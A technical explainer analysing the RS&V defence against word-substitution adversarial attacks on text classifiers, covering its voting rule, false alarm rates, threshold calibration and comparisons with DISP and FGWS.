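A masked language model could avoid the problem of wrong senses, because it chooses words to fit the sentence. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes a detector that hides words and has such a model fill the gaps, without a thesaurus. The reconstruction is meant to bring an adversarial text closer to ordinary language, and so change the classifier's output more than it would for a benign text.

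The weakness that *HQA-VLAttack* identifies for attackers also applies to the defence. A detector that fills a gap with an antonym may raise a false alarm on a benign review. Hiding many words at once makes the problem worse, because the model has less context and some of it may be the attacker's wording. The detector also has to run a second model, while RS&V only looks words up in a table.

Large language models can base replacements on both the word and its context, but their suggestions are harder to check. *CluCERT* (2025) raises this objection to an earlier method that used them. CluCERT also uses randomly altered copies, and it tries to guarantee that a language model's prediction will stay the same under a limited number of word changes. It finds replacements with WordNet and embedding similarity rather than a large language model, partly because this avoids extra model queries.

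### Specialist vocabulary and other languages

RS&V can only replace words that its source of synonyms contains. English WordNet has about 155,000 words, and Mrkšić and colleagues limited their vocabulary to the 76,427 most frequent words in a collection of film and television subtitles. Drug names, software terms and recent slang will often be missing from both, and RS&V cannot replace a missing word that an attacker inserts. An operator can rerun counter-fitting on a larger vocabulary with little computation, but the new words will benefit less if the synonym and antonym lists do not cover them.

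The same difficulty affects languages that lack a good thesaurus. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) presents a successor to counter-fitting that can also use links between words in different languages, so a language with few resources can benefit from one with many. *Morph-fitting* (2017) replaces the thesaurus with simple grammatical rules that treat inflected forms of a word as synonyms and use certain prefixes to find antonyms, such as "polite" and "impolite" in English. Inflected forms are a limited source of substitutes for a detector, because replacing "terrible" with another form of "terrible" leaves its sentiment unchanged. They could still undo an attack that depends on one exact word form.

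## How the vote becomes a verdict

Once RS&V has made its substituted copies, the second half of the algorithm turns them into a label and a decision about the input text x:

1. Classify x itself and record its label, F(x).
2. Classify each of the k copies and record the logits.
3. Add up the copies' logits separately for each class. The class with the highest total is the voted label, V(x).
4. Flag x as adversarial if V(x) differs from F(x).
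5. Output V(x) as the final label.

If z_c(xᵢ) is the logit of class c for the i-th copy, then

V(x) = the class c with the largest z_c(x₁) + z_c(x₂) + … + z_c(x_k).

The method flags a text whenever a new class wins the vote, whether the margin is narrow or wide. It has no threshold, so an operator who wants fewer false alarms has to change the substitution settings or add one.

### The browser-security example

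For example, TextFooler changed the predicted label of the news item about a browser security flaw from science and technology to world news. *Randomized Substitution and Vote for Textual Adversarial Example Detection* shows three substituted copies of the attacked version. The vote gave science and technology 93.6%, close to the 99.0% for the original item. Because this label differs from "world news", RS&V flagged the text and returned the correct label.

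The vote recovered the correct label despite poor synonyms in the copies, such as "blue" for "puts", probably because "blue" is weak evidence for any of the four news topics. DISP's single reconstruction of the attacked item also recovered the label, but with much less confidence.

The 93.6% probably comes from the average of the logits, not their sum. Dividing the sum by k, the number of copies, changes the probabilities but not the winning class. With two classes, an average lead that gives 93.6% would give almost exactly 100% if the detector summed the logits of 25 copies instead. Averaging is therefore better for using the vote's confidence as a suspicion score.

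### The output is always the voted label

Wang and colleagues describe RS&V as a detector D paired with a corrector E, which takes over only when D flags the text. In the algorithm, however, the final label is V(x) whether or not D flags the text, because V(x) equals F(x) for any text that D doesn't flag.

RS&V's restored accuracy is therefore the accuracy of a classifier that votes over random copies, as some smoothing methods also do. Removing the flag would not change any label. Detection adds the comparison with F(x), which matters to an operator who wants to reject suspicious texts or have a moderator read them.

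With two classes, the rule also makes restored accuracy equal to the detection rate on adversarial texts that the classifier gets wrong, because a voted label that differs from the wrong label must be the right one. With more classes, the detection rate can be higher than restored accuracy. For example, if an attack makes the classifier label a sports report as business news and the vote then labels it world news, RS&V has detected the attack, but the label is still wrong.

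### Adding scores or counting labels

RS&V adds the copies' logits, although the word "vote" suggests that each copy counts once. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) distinguishes this kind of logits-summed ensemble from a majority-vote ensemble, which counts the members' labels. Another common option is to add the probabilities.

Summing logits has the same winner as multiplying probabilities, and *Coupled Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2017) gives a short proof. The softmax function implies

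log p_c(xᵢ) = z_c(xᵢ) − Zᵢ, where Zᵢ = log(exp(z₁(xᵢ)) + … + exp(z_N(xᵢ))).

Zᵢ is the same for every class, so summing over the copies subtracts the same amount from every class's total and doesn't change how the classes rank. The class with the highest total logit therefore also has the highest sum of log-probabilities and the highest product of probabilities.

With two classes, each copy in effect contributes its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). A copy at 60% contributes 0.41 and a copy at 99% contributes 4.60, so one copy at 99% outweighs eleven at 60% for the other class. If the detector added probabilities instead, a copy at 99% would count only about five times as much as a copy at 60%, because it is 49 points above an even split rather than 10.

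These three sets of five copies, with two classes, show how the rules can disagree:

| Probability of the right class in each copy | Counting labels | Average probability | Sum of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 70%, 70%, 70%, 0.1% | Right, 4 to 1 | Right, 56% | Wrong, −3.5 |
| 45%, 45%, 45%, 90%, 90% | Wrong, 2 to 3 | Right, 63% | Right, +3.8 |
| 55%, 55%, 55%, 10%, 10% | Right, 3 to 2 | Wrong, 37% | Wrong, −3.8 |

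In the top row, one copy overrides the other four because it gives the right class almost no probability. *Ensembles of Vision Transformers as a New Paradigm for Automated Classification* (2022) calls this property of the geometric average a veto mechanism. It also notes that adding and multiplying probabilities always choose the same class when there are two models and two classes. If the models give one class probabilities a and b, then ab exceeds (1 − a)(1 − b) exactly when a + b exceeds 1.

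The middle row is the most favourable case for RS&V. If an attack has only just crossed the decision boundary, the copies in which it still works may favour the wrong class weakly, while the copies that break it may return to the original text's high confidence in the correct class. Summing the logits can then restore the correct label even if most copies are still misclassified. An attack that reaches high confidence can reverse this advantage, because each copy in which it still works counts heavily for the wrong class.

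Choosing between adding logits and adding probabilities often makes little difference. *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* (2013) combined about a million versions of a network by arithmetic and by geometric averaging. Across seven tasks, the two methods' test errors differed by at most 0.75 percentage points.

Recent results differ on whether averaging logits or probabilities works better. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) found logit averaging more accurate for every ensemble size from two to eight on one dataset. Calibrating the models first, so that their confidence better matched their accuracy, narrowed the gap. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules by how much probability they gave to the true labels and found neither better on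 every dataset. On IMDB, the best rule lay between the two, closer to probability averaging. Both studies combined different networks, whereas RS&V combines one network's outputs on different texts, so their results are only indirect evidence about its voting rule.

Counting labels can look far more robust than adding logits when the attacker searches against the voting system itself. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested both rules on SAFER, which classifies a text by voting over copies of it with random synonym substitutions. On AG's News, SAFER's accuracy on benign texts was 94.3% with either rule. When attacked with TextFooler, its accuracy was 31.8% with summed logits and 78.6% with counted labels.

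Most of that difference comes from how the attack searches. TextFooler relies on small falls in the score of the correct class. Counting votes over similar copies often puts nearly all the votes in one class, so a useful swap may produce no visible change and be discarded. Li and colleagues therefore recommend summed logits for testing defences. Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023) also sum logits in the attack tests in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, although their method normally counts labels. Counting votes gives no such protection against an attacker who is unaware of the detector, because that attacker finishes the text before the detector sees it.

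### What more copies can fix

The case for using many copies is easiest to see with two classes and counted labels. Let r be the probability that the classifier gives a random copy of a particular text the right label. RS&V draws the copies independently from the same text, so the number of right labels among k copies follows a binomial distribution. For 25 copies, the chance of a correct majority is

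P(correct) = Σ C(25, j) × r^j × (1 − r)^(25 − j), summed over j = 13, …, 25,

where C(25, j) is the number of ways to choose j copies out of 25.

| Copies (k) | r = 0.70 | r = 0.55 | r = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 55% | 45% |
| 5 | 84% | 59% | 41% |
| 11 | 92% | 63% | 37% |
| 25 | 98% | 69% | 31% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 84% | 16% |

Condorcet described this effect for juries in 1785. Adding votes makes the result more likely to match the choice the voters lean toward, which helps when r is above one half and hurts when it is below. Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, reach a similar conclusion about combined models. When the error measure is nonconvex, as the count of wrong labels is, adding models keeps improving an ensemble of good models and keeps worsening an ensemble of bad ones.

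The independence holds only for a given text. All the copies draw on the same synonym lists and go to the same classifier, so the same systematic errors can affect all of them. Adding copies reduces random variation in the vote, but it doesn't correct a bias towards the wrong class. If most synonyms of the attacker's word also support the wrong label, as with "a bad sheen", another hundred copies will only make the wrong verdict more certain.

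RS&V adds logits, so what matters is the average margin and not the share of copies with the right label. If the margins have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the total over k copies has mean kμ and standard deviation σ√k. For large k,

P(correct) ≈ Φ(√k × μ / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the individual margins are also normally distributed, r = 0.70 corresponds to μ/σ = 0.52, and 25 copies give the right label 99.6% of the time. For r = 0.45 the figure is 26%. Adding scores therefore amplifies the lean slightly more than counting does, in either direction. With skewed margins the two rules can even lean towards different classes, as the table of five copies shows.

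With more than two classes, the right label can win the vote even if each copy has less than a one-half chance of receiving it. Suppose each copy of a news item receives the right label with probability 0.45 and the three wrong labels with probabilities 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The right label would still get the most votes out of 25 roughly 80% of the time.

### How many copies to use

Wang and colleagues varied k, the number of copies, and found that performance was weakest with one copy and stable from about 10. They set k to 25.

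Such a curve flattens because the accuracy approaches the share of texts whose copies are more likely than not to be classified correctly. Suppose that r is 0.9 for 80% of the texts and 0.2 for the rest. The expected accuracy is then 76% with one copy, 80.5% with five and 80.0% with 25. Raising this limit would require better synonyms or a different substitution rate.

The early plateau also suggests that few texts have copies that split almost evenly, since the votes on such texts would still be changing well beyond 10 copies. This isn't conclusive, because results could be improving for texts with r just above one half and getting worse for texts with r just below it, leaving the total unchanged.

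Because the copies are random, RS&V can flag a text on one run and pass it on the next, especially when the vote is nearly even. Average accuracy does not show this inconsistency. With two classes, 25 copies and a majority vote over labels, two runs disagree 42% of the time at r = 0.55, but only 3% of the time at r = 0.70. An operator who has to explain or reproduce a decision should store the copies or the random seed.

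### The cost of voting

RS&V calls the classifier k + 1 times for each text, once for the original and once for each copy, so k = 25 takes 26 calls. The calls don't depend on each other, so the system can run them in parallel, and with enough spare hardware the delay may be close to that of a single call. The total computation is still about 26 times as large. An operator who only needs the label can save one call by not classifying the original text, since the vote doesn't use its logits.

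Moon and colleagues reduce the computation their method needs by voting in two steps. They classify a few randomised versions of the text, take the most common label and use a binomial test to check whether its lead could easily be due to chance. They classify a much larger set of versions only if the result is unclear. They expect benign texts to reach agreement more readily than adversarial ones, so ordinary inputs should usually need only the small set.

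RS&V has no such early exit, but adding one would be simple. Under an even split between two labels, the chance that five copies all receive a given label is 1/32, or 3.1%, so a unanimous vote is significant at the 5% level. Four out of five is not, since the chance of at least four is 18.8%. If 90% of texts stopped after five copies and the others continued to 25, the average would fall from 26 calls to 8. The reduction depends on how often the copies agree, and stopping early would also produce some decisions that the full vote would have reversed.

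### Learning from the full set of outputs

A vote reduces all the copies' outputs to one winning class, which discards information about how those outputs vary. Kou, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Transformation-Based Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks with a Distribution Classifier*, tried to use this information for images. They made 50 or 100 randomly altered versions of each image and recorded how each class's probability was distributed across them. Using only unattacked images, they trained a second, small classifier to predict the correct class from these distributions. They left the original network unchanged.

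This approach can correct some of the systematic errors that extra votes would reinforce. In one test on handwritten digits, random changes to the pixels led the network to misread some 8s as 2s or 3s, so a majority vote would accept the wrong digit. The second classifier can learn which spread of probabilities is typical of an altered 8, even when another digit has the most votes.

Kou and colleagues tested unattacked images that the network had classified correctly and attacked images that had fooled it. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their best type of second classifier was on average 1.7 percentage points more accurate than majority voting on the unattacked images and 5.9 points more accurate on the attacked ones. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the gains were 6.4 and 3.6 points. However, a learned classifier did worse than the vote for a few combinations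 of attack and random transformation.

On unattacked MNIST images, the accuracy of voting levelled off as the number of altered versions grew, while the learned classifier's accuracy kept rising. On attacked images, neither accuracy changed much.

The same idea would fit RS&V, which already computes a full set of logits for every copy. The operator would need labelled benign texts and have to classify many copies of each before training the second classifier. Kou and colleagues needed only 1,000 training images for MNIST but used 10,000 for CIFAR10, so the preparation could be substantial. RS&V would also lose the convenience of protecting a new classifier without additional training.

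## Accuracy on ordinary text and false alarms

Because RS&V always outputs the voted label, poor synonyms can introduce errors into ordinary traffic. *Randomized Substitution and Vote for Textual Adversarial Example Detection* measures this cost for nine combinations of dataset and classifier. Accuracy on benign text changed by between −0.9 and +1.3 percentage points. These are the extremes:

| Dataset and classifier | Classifier alone | With RS&V | Change |
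|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, Word-CNN | 87.2% | 86.3% | −0.9 |
| Yahoo! Answers, BERT | 76.7% | 75.8% | −0.9 |
| Yahoo! Answers, RoBERTa | 74.7% | 76.0% | +1.3 |

An operator who only wants correct labels therefore loses very little accuracy, and sometimes gains some, because voting over several versions of a text can also correct the classifier's ordinary mistakes. But an operator who sends flagged texts to a moderator can't tell from these figures how many will be benign.

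### Why accuracy doesn't reveal the false alarm rate

RS&V flags a benign text whenever the vote changes its label. There are three ways this can happen:

| Change of label | Share of benign texts | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong | b | Falls by b |
| Wrong to right | c | Rises by c |
| One wrong label to another | m | None |

All three count as false alarms, but the first two partly cancel out in the accuracy figure:

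change in accuracy = c − b

false alarm rate = b + c + m

Suppose a two-class classifier labels 900 of 1,000 benign texts correctly, and the vote then changes 36 correct labels to wrong ones and 36 wrong labels to correct ones. Accuracy stays at 90%, but RS&V has flagged 72 benign texts, a false alarm rate of 7.2%.

The published accuracies still put limits on the false-alarm rate. It must be at least the change in accuracy, and it can't exceed the sum of the error rates before and after voting, because a flagged text has received two different labels and at least one of them is wrong. The range is 0.9% to 26.5% (12.8% + 13.7%) for the Word-CNN on IMDB and 1.3% to 49.3% for RoBERTa on Yahoo! Answers. The real rates are probably well below the upper limits, which would require the vote to change the label of every text the classifier had misclassified.

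Wang and colleagues report no false alarm rate, and they do not describe how they chose the benign texts for their F1 scores. If each test set was half adversarial and half benign, F1 gives a tighter limit. Writing d for the detection rate and f for the false alarm rate,

F1 = 2d / (1 + d + f).

The Word-CNN's average F1 of 92.8% on Yahoo! Answers could then come from a detector that catches 87% of adversarial examples with no false alarms, or from one that catches all of them but also flags about 16% of benign texts.

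*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes et al., 2020) reports both accuracy on benign text and false alarm rates for another substitution detector, FGWS. FGWS replaces rare words with more common synonyms and flags a text if the classifier's confidence in its original label drops by more than a set amount. With RoBERTa on IMDB, the substitutions lowered accuracy on benign reviews by 0.2 points, but FGWS flagged 9.3% of those reviews. On SST-2, accuracy fell by 1.8 points and the false alarm rate was 11.4%. Part of the gap between accuracy loss and false alarms comes from FGWS's flagging rule, which can flag a text even if its label stays the same. RS&V can't flag such a text, but it can still raise many false alarms while accuracy remains stable.

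### Which benign texts raise alarms

RS&V is most likely to mishandle a benign text that the classifier gets wrong or barely gets right. If the copies of a text tend towards a wrong label, the vote will usually choose that label. This raises a false alarm if the classifier labelled the original text correctly.

Misclassified ordinary texts, like adversarial ones, often sit close to the decision boundary, and substitution can push them back across it. While developing *CHECKHARD*, Nguyen-Son and colleagues observed that misclassified originals and adversarial texts had the same characteristics. Their detector uses this similarity to correct both kinds of error, but in a detector meant to recognise attacks, it causes false alarms. RS&V will not, however, flag a text that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence in every copy.

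Including misclassified originals in a test set can therefore change the measured false alarm rate considerably. In the example of 1,000 texts, RS&V flagged 36 of the 900 correctly classified texts (4%) and 36 of the 100 misclassified ones (36%). Testing only on correctly classified originals would give a false alarm rate of 4%, while the rate over all 1,000 texts is 7.2%.

*Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) draws its benign texts from the whole test set, including those the classifier gets wrong. Other studies pair each successful adversarial text with its original, which leaves out misclassified texts because attacks normally start from texts the classifier gets right. Nguyen-Son and colleagues criticised a rival detector's evaluation for this omission, but their later *VoteTRANS* study used the same experimental setup.

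The *VoteTRANS* results are still useful for comparing texts of different lengths. Its test sets were balanced, so the false alarm rate follows from the published F1 and detection rate:

f = 2d / F1 − 1 − d

Nguyen-Son and colleagues report figures for VoteTRANS that imply false alarm rates of about 5% on IMDB, 7% on AG's News and 22% on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of film-review sentences averaging 19 words. These figures are for PWWS attacks on DistilBERT. RS&V's rates may differ because VoteTRANS substitutes one word at a time, but RS&V also had its lowest F1 scores on short texts in the tests described earlier.

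False alarms can occur even when the text is long and the classifier is confident. In one example from Mozes and colleagues, RoBERTa rated a review of a rock concert DVD as positive with 99.4% confidence. FGWS replaced "wholeheartedly" with "disagree", just before "recommend", and made about ten other substitutions. The classifier then rated the review as negative with 50.1% confidence. RS&V would have some protection against such an error, because it chooses synonyms at random and averages over 25 copies, while FGWS always picks the most common candidate and makes a single copy.

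Failed attacks, meaning texts that someone altered to fool the classifier but that it still labels correctly, are harder to categorize. Yoo and colleagues left them out of their main tests. When they included failed attacks as attacks to be detected, performance fell sharply for the subtler attacks, partly because some failed attempts are nearly identical to benign texts. RS&V will usually pass a failed attack, since the vote tends to confirm the correct label. This is harmless if the operator only wants correct labels, but not if they also want to know when somebody is probing the system.

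### When attacks are rare

As noted earlier, precision falls when attacks are rare. If π is the share of incoming texts that are attacks, then

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

If a detector flags 95% of attacks and 5% of ordinary texts, 95% of its flags are correct when half the texts are attacks, but only about 16% are correct when one text in a hundred is an attack.

The table shows the precision for other cases, with the detection rate held at 95%.

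| Share of texts that are attacks | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 68% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 49% |

As a rule of thumb, the false alarm rate must be no higher than the share of attacks in the traffic for at least half the flags to be correct. Few published tests use false alarm rates close to the low ones in the right-hand columns. Yoo and colleagues set the rate at 10% in all their experiments, and note that it should depend on how critical safety is in the application.

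Their results also show how much F1 depends on the share of adversarial texts in the test set. They tested a detector called RDE, which flags texts whose internal representation in the classifier is unusual compared with the training data. Against a stricter version of TextFooler on IMDB, with BERT as the classifier, RDE had an F1 of 95.0% on a balanced test set. With about one adversarial text for every nine benign ones, F1 fell to 73.7%, although the detection rate was 98.8% in both tests. On AG's News, where the attack succeeded on only about 5% of the texts, F1 fell from 95.4% on the balanced test set to 47.4% on the unbalanced one.

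### Adding a threshold to the vote

RS&V has no threshold, so an operator who wants fewer false alarms can only change the substitution settings, which also affects the corrected labels and the detection rate. Nguyen-Son and colleagues considered RS&V's settings hard to optimise on a validation set, so they compared their detector with FGWS instead.

A threshold on the size of the disagreement would be simpler. Let z̄_c(x) be the average logit of class c over the copies of x. The disagreement score is the lead of the strongest rival class over the original label:

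g(x) = (largest z̄_c(x) among classes other than F(x)) − z̄_F(x)(x)

The published rule flags a text when g(x) is above zero. Requiring g(x) > t, with t above zero, would not flag texts whose original label loses the vote narrowly. If the classifier labels an item business news and the copies average 2.1 for sport and 2.0 for business, g(x) is 0.1. RS&V flags the item, but a detector with t = 0.5 would not. A negative t would also flag texts whose original label wins the vote only narrowly.

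The operator can set t using benign texts alone:

1. Collect n benign texts that are typical of the traffic, including ones the classifier gets wrong.
2. Run RS&V on each text and record g(x), using the same settings and number of copies as in deployment.
3. Rank the scores from highest to lowest.
4. For a target rate α, set t to the score at rank α(n + 1), rounded down.

With 1,000 texts and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, t is the tenth-highest score. A new benign text from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 positions in the combined ranking, so its chance of scoring above t is at most 10 in 1,001. The 1,000 texts don't need correct class labels, because g(x) depends only on the classifier's outputs.

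This guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. Ten texts determine the threshold in this example, so the actual false alarm rate could easily be from 0.5% to 1.7%. With 10,000 texts, it would usually fall between 0.8% and 1.2%, but calibration would take 260,000 classifier calls.

Mozes and colleagues calibrated FGWS in a similar way, choosing the threshold so that it flagged no more than 10% of benign validation texts. The 11.4% rate on the SST-2 test set is slightly above that limit, but chance could explain the difference, because the validation set had only 872 sentences, which alone gives a sampling error of about one percentage point.

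Undetected attacks in the calibration set are a more serious problem. If 1% of the texts are attacks and the target rate is also 1%, high-scoring attacks can fill the top of the ranking and raise t above the scores of most attacks. It is safer to calibrate on texts that people have checked, or on text from trusted sources if it resembles real traffic. The operator must also recalibrate when topics or slang change, since the guarantee only covers benign texts like those in the sample.

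A higher threshold also lets more attacks through. Mozes and colleagues measured this trade-off for FGWS, using four attacks against RoBERTa:

| Limit on false alarms | Detection rate on IMDB | Detection rate on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76.4–92.0% | 57.0–74.7% |
| 1% and 5% | 33.6–90.0% | 31.7–67.2% |

The lowest figures in the second row belong to the 1% limit, since a stricter threshold can't catch more attacks than a looser one. Suppose one review in a hundred is an attack, and take the lowest detection rate on IMDB under each limit. Moving from the 10% limit to the 1% limit raises the share of flags that are correct from about 8% to 25%, but also raises the share of attacks missed from 24% to 66%. RS&V's trade-off could be better or worse, and measuring it would require both adversarial and benign texts.

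RS&V can label an attacked text correctly even when it fails to flag it, provided the operator uses the voted label for every text and applies the threshold t only to the alarm. This happens when the vote overturns the attack by too narrow a margin to raise the alarm, so no moderator sees the text. Accuracy on benign text also stays at the level reported in the nine published comparisons, whatever value of t the operator chooses.

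## Compared with detectors that work differently

RS&V replaces words at random, without identifying which ones the attacker altered. Most rival detectors rely on a more specific signal, such as how rare the words are, how much the classifier's output changes when a word is removed, or how unusual the text's representation is in the classifier's internal layers. Many of them need adversarial examples for training or access to the classifier's internals, and RS&V needs neither. Wang and colleagues compared it with two rivals, DISP and FGWS.

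### DISP repairs suspicious words

DISP is short for "learning to discriminate perturbations". Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification*, built it from two models based on BERT:

1. The first model, the discriminator, reads every token (a word or part of a word) in context and labels it as altered or original.
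2. DISP hides each suspicious token. The second model uses the two tokens on either side to predict a word vector for the gap.
3. The word whose vector is nearest to the prediction fills the gap.
4. The victim classifier labels the repaired text.

The repair doesn't have to recover the original word. Like RS&V, DISP relies on a word of similar meaning being harmless.

The discriminator has to learn from attacked texts. Zhou and colleagues trained it on misspellings and word swaps, and it handled the misspellings much better. On SST-2, it found 89% of the words with an inserted letter, and 97% of the words it marked for that attack had been altered. When the attack replaced a word with one of its ten nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors, which is closer to a synonym swap, it found 55% of the altered words, and 48% of the words it marked had been altered. On IMDB, where the reviews are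 long, both figures were about 20%, so DISP missed about four out of five such swaps and tried to repair about four unaltered words for every altered one.

### FGWS replaces rare words

FGWS is based on a finding by Mozes and colleagues that attackers tend to replace common words with rarer ones. When PWWS attacked RoBERTa on IMDB, the replaced words had an average log frequency of 6.9 in the training data, and their substitutes averaged 4.4. The typical substitute was therefore about twelve times as rare as the word it replaced (e^2.5 ≈ 12). On SST-2 it was about seven times as rare.

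Let φ(w) be the log of the number of times a word w occurs in the classifier's training data. FGWS then works as follows:

1. Select every word in the text X with φ(w) below a threshold δ.
2. Collect its WordNet synonyms and its nearest neighbours among GloVe vectors, and take the most frequent of them, w′.
3. Replace w with w′ if φ(w′) > φ(w). Call the resulting text X′.
4. If y is the label of the original text, flag X when p(y | X) − p(y | X′) > γ.

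In one example, RoBERTa rated "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" as positive with 99.9% confidence. PWWS replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous", which changed the rating to negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS happened to restore both original words, so the probability of "negative" fell to about 0.1%. DISP changed "impertinent" to "little" but left "odoriferous", and this also restored the positive label, with 79.3% confidence.

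FGWS trains no model, but Mozes and colleagues used attacked validation texts to choose δ. Its candidate words also come from ordinary GloVe vectors, where antonyms lie close together, while RS&V uses counter-fitted vectors.

In tests on RoBERTa, FGWS had a higher F1 than DISP in six of eight combinations of dataset and attack, the same F1 in one and a lower F1 in one. However, DISP covers more kinds of attack because it also learns to recognise misspellings.

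### RS&V against DISP and FGWS

Wang and colleagues randomly selected 1,000 texts from each of three datasets and attacked three classifiers with five attacks. The attacker was unaware of the detector in all 45 combinations. They tuned DISP and FGWS on validation data as the original papers describe. The table shows percentages averaged over the five attacks.

| Dataset and classifier | Accuracy under attack | F1: DISP | F1: FGWS | F1: RS&V | Restored accuracy: DISP | Restored accuracy: FGWS | Restored accuracy: RS&V |
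|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News, Word-CNN | 36.8 | 84.2 | 84.4 | 93.2 | 76.0 | 77.1 | 86.0 |
| AG's News, BERT | 65.2 | 78.9 | 87.1 | 92.1 | 84.6 | 88.4 | 91.7 |
| AG's News, RoBERTa | 72.2 | 75.7 | 83.1 | 91.6 | 85.0 | 87.4 | 90.8 |
| IMDB, Word-CNN | 5.7 | 69.2 | 86.3 | 94.5 | 49.3 | 68.9 | 80.3 |
| IMDB, BERT | 14.6 | 79.6 | 91.8 | 96.5 | 66.6 | 82.0 | 88.7 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 22.3 | 77.7 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 68.6 | 83.7 | 90.3 |
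| Yahoo! Answers, Word-CNN | 4.2 | 68.9 | 78.6 | 92.8 | 38.6 | 45.6 | 62.5 |
| Yahoo! Answers, BERT | 15.5 | 76.0 | 88.8 | 93.0 | 52.4 | 63.8 | 69.5 |
| Yahoo! Answers, RoBERTa | 26.0 | 68.3 | 87.7 | 89.8 | 51.7 | 64.7 | 67.7 |

The paper reports an average restored accuracy of 92.8% for RS&V with BERT on AG's News, but the five individual results average 91.7%, which is the figure used here.

RS&V had the highest F1 and restored accuracy in all 45 combinations, but its lead over FGWS varied widely. The lead was largest for the Word-CNN on Yahoo! Answers, where RS&V had a mean F1 of 92.8% and FGWS had 78.6%. Under TextFooler alone, that gap was 21 points. With RoBERTa on the same dataset, the means were 89.8% and 87.7%, and the gap under TextFooler was half a point.

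Word frequency can't explain this difference by itself, because all three classifiers learned from the same training data. The Word-CNN may also be easier to fool. An attacker may succeed against it with a few fairly common substitutes, which FGWS does not replace, but need more substitutes or rarer ones against BERT or RoBERTa.

Differences in restored accuracy are hard to compare across rows, because the attacks did unequal damage and the classifiers started from different levels. A fairer measure is the share of the lost accuracy that a detector wins back:

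recovered share = (restored accuracy − accuracy under attack) / (benign accuracy − accuracy under attack)

For the Word-CNN on Yahoo! Answers, RS&V recovers (62.5 − 4.2) / (69.5 − 4.2), or 89%, of the lost accuracy. Across the nine rows, RS&V recovers between 86% and 96% of the loss, FGWS between 63% and 87%, and DISP between 53% and 71%. RS&V's performance is quite steady by this measure, although its restored accuracy ranges from 62.5% to 91.7%.

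Some of RS&V's lead in F1 may come from the choice of threshold. Mozes and colleagues set FGWS's threshold to allow a false alarm rate of about 10%. At exactly that rate, on a balanced test set, even a detector that catches every attack has an F1 of only 95.2% (2 / 2.1). RS&V's averages for BERT and RoBERTa on IMDB are above that limit. But RS&V also led in restored accuracy, which this threshold doesn't affect because Mozes and colleagues calculate it from all the rewritten texts, flagged or not.

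The smallest leads could be due to chance. PWWS lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on AG's News only from 93.5% to 78.7%, so it produced roughly 150 adversarial texts out of 1,000. For one attack on BERT, RS&V led FGWS by 90.8% to 90.5%, a difference that means little with samples of a few hundred.

RS&V does not seem to need the same source of synonyms as the attacker. Its F1 averaged 94.6% against PSO, the highest for any of the five attacks, even though PSO takes its synonyms from HowNet, which RS&V doesn't use. Its lowest average, 91.5%, was against PWWS, which uses WordNet, as RS&V does. The ranking of the attacks is uncertain, though, because PWWS produced relatively few adversarial texts against BERT and RoBERTa, and F1 falls when attacks are a smaller part of the test set.

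### A less favourable test

A second comparison of the same three detectors gave much worse results for RS&V. Yang and Li (2023), in *The Best Defense is Attack*, attacked BERT with PWWS, TextFooler and BAE on four datasets. Two of them, SST-2 and a set of Amazon reviews, are sentiment tasks with two classes. These are the detection rates for FGWS and RS&V:

| Dataset | PWWS: FGWS | PWWS: RS&V | TextFooler: FGWS | TextFooler: RS&V | BAE: FGWS | BAE: RS&V |
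|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 65.2% | 83.7% | 68.9% | 82.4% | 44.3% | 47.0% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 65.8% | 65.0% | 68.6% | 74.2% | 58.6% | 37.4% |
| SST-2 | 40.3% | 36.9% | 42.8% | 39.7% | 43.8% | 19.8% |
| Amazon | 44.5% | 29.6% | 45.8% | 40.7% | 42.3% | 38.6% |

RS&V did better than FGWS on AG's News, but FGWS caught more attacks in all six tests on SST-2 and Amazon, which Wang and colleagues did not use. Yang and Li attribute the older detectors' weak results on these two datasets to short texts. BAE attacks were also hard for RS&V to detect, as in the tests by Moraliyage and colleagues described earlier.

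Yang and Li give no false alarm rates for DISP, FGWS or RS&V, so a higher detection rate may only mean that a detector flags more texts of every kind. The RS&V results are also inconsistent. Because RS&V flags every text it corrects, its restored accuracy on adversarial texts can't exceed its detection rate, but in 11 of the 12 tests it does. Most of the gaps are about a percentage point or less, which separate random runs could produce, but for PWWS on Amazon the published rates are 29.6% for detection and 45.3% for correction. Either the implementation differed from the published algorithm or one of the numbers is wrong.

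The two studies' results also conflict where they overlap. Wang and colleagues report an F1 of 91.0% for RS&V against PWWS with BERT on Yahoo! Answers. That F1 requires a detection rate of at least 0.91 / (2 − 0.91), or 83%, even with no false alarms. Yang and Li measured a detection rate of 65.0%. Their version of the attack, their classifier or their settings for RS&V must have differed. An operator can't know in advance which result a new system will resemble.

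Yang and Li ran the comparison to test their own method, RAPID. It trains the classifier and a detector together, using texts attacked with PWWS, TextFooler and BAE. When the detector flags a text, RAPID attacks it again to make the classifier change its suspected wrong label. It makes three repaired versions and takes the label of the one whose internal representation is most similar to the others.

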